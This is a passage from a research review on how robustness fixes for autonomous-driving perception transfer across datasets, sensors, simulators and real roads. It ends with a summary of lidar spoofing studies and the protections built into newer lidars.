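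Fixes for a change of place or car need different amounts of information about the target. Size normalisation needs a few average object sizes, self-training needs unlabelled recordings, test-time adaptation uses the data the car collects as it drives, and domain generalisation needs no target information. One might expect fixes that need less information to recover less of the lost performance.

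### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

Wang, Chen and colleagues found that detectors usually noticed the cars in a new country but drew boxes of the wrong size. When they lowered the required overlap between predicted and true boxes on KITTI to below 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well as the one trained on KITTI. Giving each detected car its true size, without changing the box's position or heading, raised the KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 12.3 to 63.0.

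A lidar measures only the sides of a car that face it, so the network has to infer the remaining dimensions from the cars in its training data. The best-selling car in Germany at the time was about 4 metres long, while the best seller in the United States was a pickup about 5 metres long. If a car is 3.9 metres long, 1.6 wide and 1.5 high, and the detector predicts a box of 4.8 by 1.9 by 1.7 metres around it, the true box fills only 60% of the predicted one, so the detection counts as wrong.

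Size normalisation corrects the training data in four steps:

1. Subtract the average length, width and height of cars in the source from the averages in the target.
2. Add these differences to every labelled car box in the source.
3. Stretch or shrink the lidar points inside each box to fit, and put them back in the scan.
4. Train the existing detector further on the altered scans.

The table gives average precision (AP) for cars up to 70 metres away, including partly hidden ones. The fourth column gives the AP when the researchers instead continued training on ten labelled scenes from the target dataset.

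| Source → target | No fix | Size normalisation | Ten labelled scenes | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI → Argoverse | 22.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 | 42.8 |
| KITTI → nuScenes | 8.8 | 15.8 | 12.4 | 20.5 |
| KITTI → Lyft | 34.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 | 65.5 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 12.6 | 49.4 | 54.4 | 67.7 |
| Argoverse → KITTI | 33.3 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 66.7 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 10.1 | 30.8 | 44.5 | 66.7 |
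| Lyft → KITTI | 33.9 | 58.9 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 12.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 66.7 |

Size normalisation helped in all eight cases, with gains of 7.0 to 37.1 points. It closed 60 to 72% of the gap for the four pairs that start from KITTI, but only 26% from Argoverse to KITTI.

A simpler version of the fix added the same size differences to the detector's finished boxes instead of changing the training data, and it lowered the score in six of the eight cases. In the Lyft-to-KITTI case, the score fell from 33.9 to 6.9. According to the researchers, the detector already adjusts its boxes a little to the sizes it encounters, so adding the full difference overcorrects.

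Wang, Chen and colleagues concluded that car size accounted for most of the loss in accuracy between datasets, but that conclusion depends on the scoring rule. nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres, so a box of the wrong size in the right place still counts as correct, and mAP would show little of the loss from wrong sizes or the gain from correcting them. The average car sizes in their main experiment also came from the target dataset's own labels, although they suggest that a developer could get them from vehicle registration offices or sales figures.

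### Self-training on unlabelled scans

*ST3D* uses unlabelled scans from the target. Plain self-training worked poorly for lidar detection, presumably because the detector also learns from its own mistaken labels. The method therefore adds several safeguards:

1. Train on the source with randomly resized objects, as described earlier.
2. Run the detector on the target scans. An extra output estimates how much each box overlaps a real object, and the software ranks the boxes by this estimate.
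3. Treat high-scoring boxes as objects and low-scoring ones as background, and ignore those in between.
4. Compare the boxes with those from earlier rounds, merge the ones that agree and discard those that repeatedly fail to reappear.
5. Train on the remaining boxes with harder and harder augmentation, then return to step 2.

Step 3 avoids labelling doubtful cases as background. For example, if the detector gives a half-hidden cyclist a middling score, labelling the cyclist as background would teach the network to miss similar people.

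*ST3D++*, a refinement from the same year, raised car AP from 54.1 to 62.4 for transfer from nuScenes to KITTI, but only from 59.2 to 59.9 for transfer from Waymo to Lyft. It also reports results for self-training that starts from a size-normalised detector, and the table gives the resulting change in AP for the original method.

| Source → target | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
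| Waymo → KITTI | +11.5 | +3.6 | +6.9 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | +8.4 | −2.1 | −9.9 |
| Waymo → Lyft | −1.3 | +0.8 | −3.9 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | +0.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

Size normalisation improved scores for cars a lot when the target dataset was recorded in Germany. Waymo and Lyft were both recorded in the United States, so there was probably little difference in car size to correct between them. From nuScenes to KITTI, the fix helped with cars but cut the score for cyclists almost in half, from 21.2 to 11.3, which an evaluation on cars alone would have missed.

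### Adapting while the car drives

Self-training happens before the car enters service, while test-time adaptation continues on the road, using each new frame. One form of test-time adaptation recalculates the averages that a network uses to scale its internal features, because the averages from daytime training are wrong at night. Another changes the weights to make the network's predictions more confident. If the network assigns an object a 60% probability of being a pole and a 40% probability of being a pedestrian, the update raises the probability of "pole", even if the object is a pedestrian.

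These updates can help when a change affects the whole image in a similar way, as darkness does, but they can't supply information the sensors didn't capture. A camera detector that misjudges distance because of a new focal length could become more confident in its wrong estimate.

Errors can also build up over time, a problem called drift. Developers commonly guard against it by taking the labels from a teacher model whose weights are a running average of the student's. Suppose each update blends 99.9% of the teacher's weights with 0.1% of the student's, and the car updates ten times a second. The original weights make up 37% of the teacher after 100 seconds and 5% after five minutes, so a long queue in a tunnel could leave the car with a model adjusted to tunnels. Developers can limit drift by updating only a few weights or by regularly resetting the model to a stored copy, but both measures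 limit how far the model can adapt.

Drift makes the gain hard to measure. If researchers reset the model before each new condition, they can't see errors that accumulate from one condition to the next. A more realistic test would run the model through one long drive with changing conditions and then test it again on the source data. Even a model that passes will keep changing as it drives, so by the end of a day it will differ from the one that engineers approved.

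### Training on altered cars and accumulated scans

Domain generalisation methods use only source data. One of them, adversarial augmentation, makes the training objects harder to recognise. The developer searches for small shifts of the lidar points on a labelled car that cause a trained network to misclassify it, then retrains the network with the altered cars included. If the software moves each point only along its laser beam, and moves neighbouring points together, the result could look like a dented or unusually shaped car. If it moves every point independently, the result may not resemble any real car, and training on it may help little. Because the method changes the shapes of objects, it probably helps more with unfamiliar vehicles than with an unfamiliar lidar.

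*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* leaves the input scan unchanged and gives the network a harder task during training. The software merges successive scans into one dense map and removes the trails of moving objects. The network receives only a single scan, but must label all the points in the dense map and identify the empty space between the lidar and the surfaces. This should make the network depend less on the ring pattern of one lidar. The car does not need the extra output, so the fix adds no computing time on the road.

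The table gives mIoU for single-source training. The last two rows repeat two of the pairs with a slightly different list of classes.

| Source → target | No fix | Accumulated scans | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | +7.5 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | +6.8 |
| KITTI → Waymo | 36.3 | 36.0 | −0.3 |
| nuScenes → KITTI | 48.7 | 47.2 | −1.5 |
| Waymo → KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | −1.7 |
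| KITTI → nuScenes | 36.4 | 34.5 | −1.9 |
| nuScenes → KITTI, other classes | 45.2 | 46.2 | +1.0 |
| KITTI → nuScenes, other classes | 28.3 | 32.5 | +4.2 |

Tests on only nuScenes and Waymo would have shown a gain of about 7 points in both directions, while tests on only KITTI and Waymo would have shown a small loss. The choice of class list also changed whether the result was a gain or a loss. The two lists differ mainly in how they divide ground and vegetation; for instance, one merges grass and other terrain with vegetation. Each setting has a single score, so losses of 1 or 2 points may be due to chance.

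The study suggests that the pattern arises because nuScenes and Waymo consist mostly of dense city driving, while KITTI also includes highways and less populated areas, but it did not test this explanation. It doesn't attribute the pattern to the lidars, because these differ in all three datasets.

### Altering camera images for a radar-camera detector

Qiu and colleagues applied a fix that uses no target data to radar-camera detectors. It splits each training image into frequencies, as a sound can be split into tones. The strength of each frequency carries much of the lighting, contrast and texture, while its phase determines where edges lie. The fix changes the strengths using patterns learned from the source images but keeps the phases, so objects stay in place. It then measures how this change affects the merged camera and radar features, and trains the detector to tolerate similar shifts.

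Three detectors were trained on View-of-Delft, a Dutch dataset, and tested on TJ4DRadSet, a Chinese one, and then the roles were reversed. In all six cases, the fix raised mAP on the new dataset by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which closed 25 to 40% of the gap to detectors trained on that dataset. It added only 0.6 to 1.1 points on the training dataset. Four other generalisation methods changed the scores on the new dataset by between −1.0 and +1.7 points.

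The gains are much more even than those from accumulated scans, but they come from only one pair of datasets. Qiu and colleagues also chose four of the fix's settings based on scores on the labelled target data, which may make the gains too high. Kay and colleagues pointed out this problem for other detectors.

### Whether more information about the target recovers more

The results so far only weakly support the idea that a fix needs more information to recover more performance. Size normalisation, which uses only a few averages, did better than ten labelled scenes in four of eight cases.

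In *Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared fixes that use target data with fixes that don't, all on the same network. They trained it on scans from a drone and tested it on scans from a vehicle in French cities and from an aircraft over a German town. Their own method, CVGC, creates several versions of each training scene by adding or removing points and by simulating what a sensor at a different height, from 2 to 64 metres, would have recorded. The network learns to give the same answers for all of them.

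| Fix | Target data used | mIoU, vehicle scans | mIoU, aircraft scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 66.1 | 31.2 |
| CoSMix | Unlabelled scans | 71.8 | 38.7 |
| PolarMix | None | 55.2 | 37.3 |
| DGLSS | None | 64.2 | 37.0 |
| UniMix | None | 58.9 | 35.7 |
| CVGC | None | 72.9 | 55.2 |

CVGC did slightly better on the vehicle scans than CoSMix, which had used unlabelled scans from the target. However, three of the four methods without target data did worse on the vehicle scans than no fix. Those three, trained on the same source, all helped on the aircraft scans. Researchers designed these methods for lidars on cars, which may partly explain their failure with a drone as the source.

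A fix designed without knowledge of the target therefore appears less reliable, but this doesn't set a firm limit on how much it can help. Its assumptions about the target matter more. For instance, DGLSS imitates sparser lidars by removing beams, and according to the accumulated-scan study, it has more difficulty moving from a sparse lidar to a dense one.

Labels from the target dataset still help a model that already has a robustness fix. Qiu and colleagues added 10, 20 or 30% of the labelled target recordings to the training data. A detector without the fix needed about 20% of the labels to match one with the fix and no target labels. With 30% of the labels, the fix still added 2.6 to 3.2 points, about half of its gain without target labels. A developer who labels a modest number of recordings in a new city will therefore gain less from the fix, though combining the two gave the highest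 scores.

### What remains in Paris

*Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues, 2026) tests how well current lidar networks trained on nuScenes or SemanticKITTI label points in ParisLuco3D, a Paris dataset designed for testing networks trained on other datasets. ParisLuco3D uses the same model of 32-beam lidar as nuScenes, so moving from nuScenes to Paris changes the place and the weather but not the type of lidar. SemanticKITTI uses a 64-beam lidar.

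| Network | nuScenes, at home | nuScenes → Paris | SemanticKITTI, at home | SemanticKITTI → Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | 73.5 | 32.5 | 64.3 | 33.3 |
| SPVCNN | 72.6 | 32.1 | 65.3 | 31.5 |
| CENet | 73.3 | 31.6 | 62.6 | 2.9 |
| HARP-NeXt | 77.1 | 28.7 | 65.1 | 18.8 |
| FRNet | 75.1 | 28.5 | 66.0 | 3.4 |
| Cylinder3D | 76.1 | 17.1 | 63.2 | 25.5 |

Even with the same type of lidar, the best network scored only 32.5 mIoU in Paris. FRNet had the highest score on SemanticKITTI but almost failed in Paris, so the SemanticKITTI ranking was a poor guide to choosing a network. FRNet and CENet convert each scan into an image whose rows correspond roughly to the lidar's beams, so a change from 64 to 32 beams alters the whole image.

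The averages somewhat understate performance on common objects. The Minkowski network trained on nuScenes scored 78.1 on cars and 51.7 on pedestrians in Paris, but 0.3 on traffic cones and zero on trailers, which every network missed.

All the networks were trained with standard augmentation, and those trained on SemanticKITTI also used PolarMix. Abou Haidar and colleagues report no Paris scores for networks trained without these measures, so the scores do not show whether the measures helped. The test also has no oracle for Paris, and part of the difference from the home scores may come from harder scenes, including rain, umbrellas and water on the road.

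### More varied data and foundation models

Some researchers expect robustness fixes to become unnecessary. A fix usually compensates for something missing from the training data, so a model trained on enough cities, seasons and sensors should have less to compensate for. The same reasoning applies to foundation models, which are large networks trained first on huge, mostly unlabelled datasets and then for a specific task. A masked autoencoder, for example, learns to fill in hidden parts of images, which requires no labels.

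In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception*, a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, Sathyam and Li (2025) argue that broad pretraining lets a model adapt more easily to new conditions. They rate generalisation as "high" for foundation models and "low" for conventional networks, though these ratings summarise the field and are not test results. They list computing demands and failures on unfamiliar data among the remaining problems.

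The accumulated-scan study provides a direct, small-scale test, because it also trained on two datasets at once and tested on the third.

| Target | Best single source | Same source, with fix | Two sources | Two sources, with fix | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 45.0 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 52.0 | 74.7 |
| nuScenes | 43.4 | 50.2 | 52.7 | 54.9 | 69.7 |
| KITTI | 49.2 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 51.7 | 61.1 |

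Adding a second dataset raised the score on all three targets, by 2.8 to 9.3 points, whereas the fix helped on only two of them. When the training data were more varied, the fix's gain also shrank from 7.5 to 1.4 points on Waymo and from 6.8 to 2.2 on nuScenes. Both results support the view that varied training data can replace special fixes.

Models trained on two datasets still scored 9 to 24 points below models trained on the target dataset. Compared with models trained on each dataset alone, a model trained on all three scored 4.3 points lower on nuScenes and 5.8 lower on Waymo, but 2.5 higher on KITTI. The accumulated-scan study concludes that simply pooling data does not solve the problem. But three datasets are a tiny collection by the standards of foundation models, so this is weak evidence against much larger collections.

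Evidence from models with broader pretraining is mixed. VL2V-ADiP, which Qiu and colleagues tested, transfers knowledge from a large model trained on images and text. It changed the target score by between −1.0 and +1.7 points, although it was designed for image classification. SPOT (2025) pretrains lidar networks to predict which parts of a scene are occupied, and these networks transferred well between datasets. However, its training also imitates lidars with different beams, which is itself a fix for sensor differences. In the competition with scans from drones and robot dogs, the winning team trained on six driving datasets and still attributed 5.1 points to levelling the scans.

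Whether more data can replace a robustness fix depends partly on why the model fails. More varied data should help a model that has never encountered a Parisian street, but it can't supply information that is missing from the input. For example, a network often can't determine distance from an image without the camera's focal length. Larger datasets will probably replace some fixes for unfamiliar scenery and objects sooner than they replace corrections for sensor geometry.

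### Confounded causes, mismatched labels and reused datasets

Datasets differ in many ways at once, so a fix can improve results for a reason other than the intended one. Size normalisation, for example, changes the spacing of the points on a car as well as its size, and accumulating scans gives the network more labelled points as well as a denser point cloud. The explanation for a gain is therefore less certain than the gain itself. Repeating the test on two datasets recorded with the same type of lidar, such as nuScenes and ParisLuco3D, would help separate the causes.

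Some differences in scores between datasets come from labelling rules rather than perception. Researchers have to merge or drop classes until two datasets match, and the accumulated-scan results switched between gains and losses depending on how they did this. Zhao and colleagues attribute their method's weak results on street furniture to datasets defining the category differently. A model can label such an object correctly by the source dataset's rules and still lose points on the target. A few labelled examples from the target could recover those points, but fixes for fog, sensors or scenery would not.

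The field also relies on a handful of datasets. KITTI is the source or target in most of the lidar comparisons above, although it covers only one German city and, according to the accumulated-scan study, has a small validation set that lacks variety. Developers who try many versions of a method on the same few dataset pairs will keep the versions that suit those pairs. A dataset that nobody has used for tuning is a fairer test, but only until researchers start choosing settings by its scores.

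## Driving tests in simulation and on the road

Most of the scores reported so far come from recordings, where the software's decisions don't affect the next image. In a closed-loop test, the system drives a simulated or real car, so its steering and braking affect what the sensors record next. Such a test can show whether a better perception score leads to fewer crashes. Three of the five studies below compare a system with and without a fix. The other two test only unmodified systems, so they provide only indirect evidence about transfer.

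### How perception scores and driving can diverge

If darkness makes a steering network aim one degree too far to the right, its error on a recording is one degree in every frame, and its score is nearly perfect. On the road at 20 km/h, the same error makes the car drift about 10 centimetres sideways every second. After ten seconds the car is a metre off its line, and the camera shows the street from a position that hardly appears in the training data, so the next errors are likely to be larger. Feedback can also help, because a network that steers back whenever the car is off-centre will cancel small errors that would lower its score on a recording.

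The value of a perception gain also depends on when it arrives. Researchers at the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judged detectors by whether they recognised a stop sign before the car reached its stopping distance:

$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

Here *s* is the speed in km/h, *r* the reaction time in seconds and *f* the friction of the road. At 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). A fix that lets a detector recognise the sign at 45 metres instead of 30 would raise its detection score, but it wouldn't change whether the car stops in time, because 30 metres is already enough on the dry road and 45 metres is still too short on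 the wet one.

Vassilev and colleagues tested five off-the-shelf detectors in the CARLA simulator under different weather and with objects partly hiding the sign. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most. A few drives with a real vehicle showed the same trend, but the study compares them with the simulation only qualitatively. It tested no robustness fix and used no planner, so it can inform how much perception a car needs but doesn't show whether fixes transfer.

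### Seven driving models on altered routes

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic. One contains a standard CARLA situation, or none, and the other introduces a change that CARLA's usual scenarios don't include, such as an animal crossing in place of a pedestrian. The researchers ran seven published driving models three times on every route. The table gives the harmonic mean of the success rate and a driving score that falls with infractions.

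| Model | Input | Familiar routes | Altered routes | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 41.2 | 33.9 | −18% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.5 | 48.5 | −8% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 80.8 | 67.5 | −17% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions from the simulator | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25% |

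TCP's score dropped only slightly because it was already low on the familiar routes, and TCP still scored lowest on the altered routes. The stronger models' scores dropped by different amounts depending on the kind of change. The next table averages the results of the four models that scored above 70 on the familiar routes.

| What changed | Example | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that need no reaction | Construction site beside the road | −4% |
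| An unfamiliar reason to slow down or stop | Animal instead of pedestrian | −7% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to steer around | Parked car at an odd angle | −34% |
| A situation that calls for new behaviour | Road completely blocked | −54% |

The last figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. A blocked road is compared with the same road when empty, so the altered route is harder as well as unfamiliar. The altered routes could still be driven, since a rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues had adapted to the new scenarios scored 94.6 on them.

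Some failures occurred despite correct perception. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road, planned to continue at full speed and hit it. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact position of every object, yet its score at construction sites fell from 100 to 0 when the traffic cones were missing and only the large warning sign remained, apparently because it had learned to change lanes in response to cones. Perception errors also did not always cause failures. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD misjudged the angle of parked cars but still drove around them.

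PlanT 2.0's results show roughly what a perfect perception fix could achieve. On the altered routes, it did worse than TransFuser++, which relied on its own camera and lidar. The two planners differ in other ways, but better perception alone would not have prevented many of these failures.

None of the seven models was run both with and without a fix. SimLingo's language-model training and TransFuser++'s lidar might count as fixes, but the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of either. A developer could isolate a fix's effect by running one model with and without it on both halves of each pair. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation.

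### Damaging the sensor data of a real car

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, altered the sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat while it drove itself at 20 km/h along a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They prepared 41 kinds of damage to camera images and 31 to lidar scans. A small network turned the camera images directly into steering commands, while a conventional system with separate perception and planning stages processed the lidar scans.

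They first applied the damage to a 128-second recording and measured how much it changed the steering commands or how many detections survived. The change in steering had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the failure rate on the road. For lidar, the loss of detections had a correlation of 0.40 with failures. The five worst kinds of camera damage on the recording did not overlap with the five worst on the road, but this comparison means little because most combinations of damage and strength can only have had one road run, so many tie for the highest failure rate.

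The divergence is clearer in individual lidar results. Randomly thinning the point cloud removed about a quarter of the detections on average, but the car still finished the route at the greatest strength. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered points, removed less than 4%, but the car failed at all three strengths. During the road runs, parked vehicles briefly vanished from the detections and reappeared, so the planner received unstable information about the street. The offline measure also counts only the original detections that remain, so it misses false ones, which stray points could easily create.

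For the road test, snow simulations had to run on the car's computer within 0.2 seconds per lidar scan, but two physics-based ones took 22 and 36 seconds. The researchers therefore wrote simpler versions for live use. Artificial camera fog was also too slow, so the study has no road result for it.

A developer who chooses a fix because it reduces errors on recordings may therefore pick the wrong one for the road. But this part of the study tested only unmodified systems, so it can't show how often that happens.

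### Retraining on damaged images in a simulator

In an earlier paper, *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), two of them from the same group, collected 32 kinds of image damage, including noise, blur, artificial snow and fog, black patches and changes of colour. As a fix, they retrained two camera systems on images damaged in these ways and tested both in simulated weather.

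One system that labels every pixel of an image was trained on clear-weather images from Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of some KITTI streets. It was then trained for one more pass on damaged images of a street that was not in the first training set, and tested on another street.

| Condition on the test street | mIoU before | mIoU after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 66.3 | 71.8 | +5.5 |
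| Morning | 66.7 | 70.9 | +4.2 |
| Overcast | 66.9 | 70.7 | +3.8 |
| Sunset | 68.5 | 74.8 | +6.3 |
| Fog | 36.5 | 52.0 | +15.5 |
| Rain | 38.5 | 65.0 | +26.5 |

The gain in clear weather probably comes partly from the extra street. Subtracting that gain from the others leaves 10 points in fog, 21 in rain and about zero in the other conditions. The largest gain was in rain, even though rain was not among the kinds of damage used in training, which is encouraging for transfer. But simulated rain is a uniform effect produced by one graphics engine, so it may be easier to learn to ignore than real rain.

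The other system keeps a car in its lane and controls its speed. They retrained it by a method they call continuous learning:

1. Let the original network drive on two new random roads while the software damages its camera images.
2. Run a conventional controller in the background, which knows the exact course of the road and records the correct steering and speed at every moment.
3. Train the network for one pass on the damaged images and the controller's commands.

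Because the network drives in step 1, the new data include the off-centre positions that its own errors lead to. Recordings of good driving lack these positions.

| Simulated condition | Roads failed before | Roads failed after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 3 |
| Dawn | 6 | 5 |
| Dark and overcast | 7 | 2 |
| Rain | 8 | 3 |
| Snow | 9 | 3 |
| Moonlight | 11 | 3 |
| Starlight | 11 | 3 |
| Fog | 12 | 6 |

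The study describes 15 test roads, but its success rates match a total of 14. It gives the original network a success rate of 5% in dark, overcast conditions, although seven failures on 14 roads would make the rate 50%. The 5% is probably a misprint, in which case the 80-point improvement that the study reports for this condition is also wrong.

Across the seven altered conditions, failures fell from 64 to 25. The retrained network failed on three roads each in clear weather, rain, snow, moonlight and starlight. These may be the same three roads, with a layout that the network can't handle in any condition. Fog remained hard even though the training included artificial fog.

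The study is a limited test of transfer because Lambertenghi and colleagues did not retrain a copy of the model on the new roads without damage. Without that comparison, the study can't separate the effect of the damage from that of the added roads. They also warn that gains in simulation may not carry over to real driving.

### The same kind of fix in real glare, mud and rain

In the 2026 study, Lambertenghi and colleagues added one damaged copy of every training image and trained the Passat's steering network further on the enlarged set. Both the original and the retrained network then drove the full 450-metre street three times in each of five real conditions.

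| Real condition | Runs completed without the fix | Runs completed with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Each condition had only three runs, but the result was similar in all four difficult conditions. The retrained network also stayed about 14% closer to the reference path in ordinary conditions, so the fix did not appear to worsen driving there.

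This is direct evidence that a fix made with artificial damage can improve driving in real bad conditions. The gain looks far larger than the fraction of a point that stylised training added to detection scores in real rain and snow. One reason may be that each run counts as either a success or a failure, so a modest improvement in steering can turn a failure into a success by keeping the car from hitting a parked vehicle.

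The test provides less evidence about other kinds of transfer, because the network was trained and tested on the same street with the same car and camera, though in different seasons. The artificial damage included raindrops, sun glare and dark splatter, which resemble three of the four real conditions. The original network was also fragile, failing two of three attempts even on a wet road, and a stronger system would have less to gain. The enlarged training set also meant more training, and no control version received the same amount of extra training on clean images.

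Neither study reports how well the retrained network drove with the artificial damage it was trained on, so the share of the gain that carries over to real conditions is unknown.

### Simulators compared with the road

The two studies used similar steering networks and much of the same damage software, so they can be roughly compared. In 2025 Lambertenghi and colleagues drove in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separate network trained for each. The table lists six kinds of damage for which the two simulators gave very different results. For the real car, it gives the greatest damage strength, on a scale of 1 to 5, at which the car finished its route.

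| Damage to the camera image | Udacity, runs completed | Donkey Car, runs completed | Real car, greatest strength completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped or inverted colours | 24% | 82% | 2 |
| Artificial snow | 30% | 96% | 5 |
| Two parts of the image blended | 54% | 90% | 2 |
| Sharpening | 60% | 94% | 5 |
| Compression artefacts | 66% | 98% | 2 |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% | 5 |

Neither simulator predicted which damage would stop the real car. Artificial snow was among the worst kinds in Udacity but harmless on the road. Compression artefacts hardly mattered in Donkey Car but made the real car oversteer. The table suggests that a developer who used one simulator to choose which damage to train against could pick the wrong kinds. It doesn't show that simulators are useless, because the roads, images and network versions all differed.

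Retraining as a whole reduced failures both in simulation and on the road, but its effect on steadiness differed. In the simulator, the retrained network's path within the lane became less steady in every condition except fog, whereas on the road its steering became smoother in most conditions. The two studies measure steadiness differently. The simulator figures also cover only completed roads, and the network completed harder roads than it did before retraining.

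### Rejecting surprising sensor input

Retraining prepares a network for particular kinds of damage. Another approach is to try to recognise and ignore bad sensor data of any kind. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to driving systems built on a world model, a network that learns to predict how a situation will develop after each action.

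Let *h* be the model's summary of what has happened so far, *x* the current sensor data and *z* its estimate of the current situation. The model can estimate *z* from *h* alone, as a prediction, or from *h* and *x* together. The surprise is the distance between these two probability distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{surprise} = \text{KL}\big[\,q(z \mid h, x)\;\|\;p(z \mid h)\,\big]$$

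The surprise is near zero if the sensor data fit the prediction and grows as noise increases. With several sensors, the software calculates the surprise for each one while blanking the others, ranks them, and drives using a combination of sensors with low surprise. During training it blanks random sensors so that a missing sensor does not itself cause a large surprise.

When the car has only one camera and cannot switch to another, the software compares each image with the model's reconstruction of it. If the difference is more than five standard deviations above the average for normal driving, the car discards the image and relies on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives.

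In the CARLA simulator, Zollicoffer and colleagues applied random noise, glare, unstable brightness and delayed frames to several sensors at once, on a stop-sign task, a right turn and a four-lane road. Their method generally kept the highest scores as up to five inputs failed, although delayed frames reduced every method's score. At least one input always remained intact. Several inputs were overhead maps of the road and traffic drawn by the simulator, which no real sensor provides.

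In the single-camera test, the five-standard-deviation limit came only from undamaged driving, but it worked for random noise, glare, unstable brightness, colour fringing and blocked parts of the image. In this simulator, the fix therefore worked for failures it had not been tuned on. Another comparison shows how tuning to one failure can be a drawback. It tested rejection by surprise against an ordinary image classifier trained to reject frames with random noise, on the four-lane road with 75% of frames damaged. Higher scores are better.

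| Damage | Classifier trained on random noise | Rejection by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked parts of the image | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringing | −188 | 106 |
| Unstable brightness | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The classifier was much better on the types of damage it was trained on and on blocked images, but much worse on the rest. Rejection by surprise gave a smaller but more even benefit across conditions. Its scores varied so much between runs that the spread exceeded the average in every row, so the exact figures are uncertain.

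The method still depends on the source environment, because it learns what is normal from the simulated roads used for training. In an unfamiliar city, it might reconstruct ordinary streets poorly and discard good images, but the study didn't test a change of place. The car might also discard images of real but unusual hazards, such as a wall across the road or a crocodile on it, both of which appear in Fail2Drive. While the car ignores its only camera, it can't detect anything new, and at 50 km/h it travels 14 metres every second. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that the car could pull over in such cases, but they did not test this.

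## Tests of defences against deliberate attack

Unlike fog, an attacker can look for the time, place or sensor for which a defence is weakest, and can change the attack after learning how the defence works. The average gain is therefore a reasonable measure of a weather fix, but it can badly overstate the value of a defence against attack.

Security researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that have the intended effect. The car may detect an object that isn't there, miss one that is, or misread a sign. The gain from a defence is the fall in this rate. Suppose a defence gives these results:

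| Condition | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80% | 10% |
| Rain | 80% | 15% |
| Night | 80% | 75% |

The average gain is about 47 points, but the gain against an attacker who can wait until dark is 5 points. If *a* is the attack success rate in condition *i*, then

$$\text{Gain against an adversary} = \max_i a_i^{\text{without}} - \max_i a_i^{\text{with}}$$

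Real attackers have less freedom than this because they may lack equipment, knowledge or access. The formula also covers only the attacks and conditions that someone has tested, so a defence has to transfer to new attacks as well as to new sensors and environments.

### Protections built into lidars

Until 2023, researchers had tested attacks on lidar almost entirely on one model, the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, measured nine lidars, three from Velodyne's older generation and six newer ones. They found three features that could hinder an attacker:

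- Simultaneous firing sends out several laser pulses at once. A false echo then affects several points in the same way, so an attacker can't place each point separately.
- Timing randomisation varies the moment of each laser shot, so an outsider can't predict it.
- Pulse fingerprinting sends a pair of pulses for each measurement, and the lidar accepts only echoes with the expected interval between them.

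Manufacturers introduced timing randomisation and fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with each other, so any security benefit is a by-product. For the seven lidars with published counts, the table shows how many false points the researchers could add to a scan and how many real points they could remove.

| Lidar | Protection | False points added | Real points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
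| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Simultaneous firing | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios 5515 | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 4,108 |
| Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| RealSense L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | about 206,000 |
| OS1-32 | Timing randomisation, simultaneous firing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 | 113 |

The counts don't reflect protection alone, because some lidars record far more points than others. The OS1-32 looks almost immune only because the researchers had no laser that matched its unusual wavelength.

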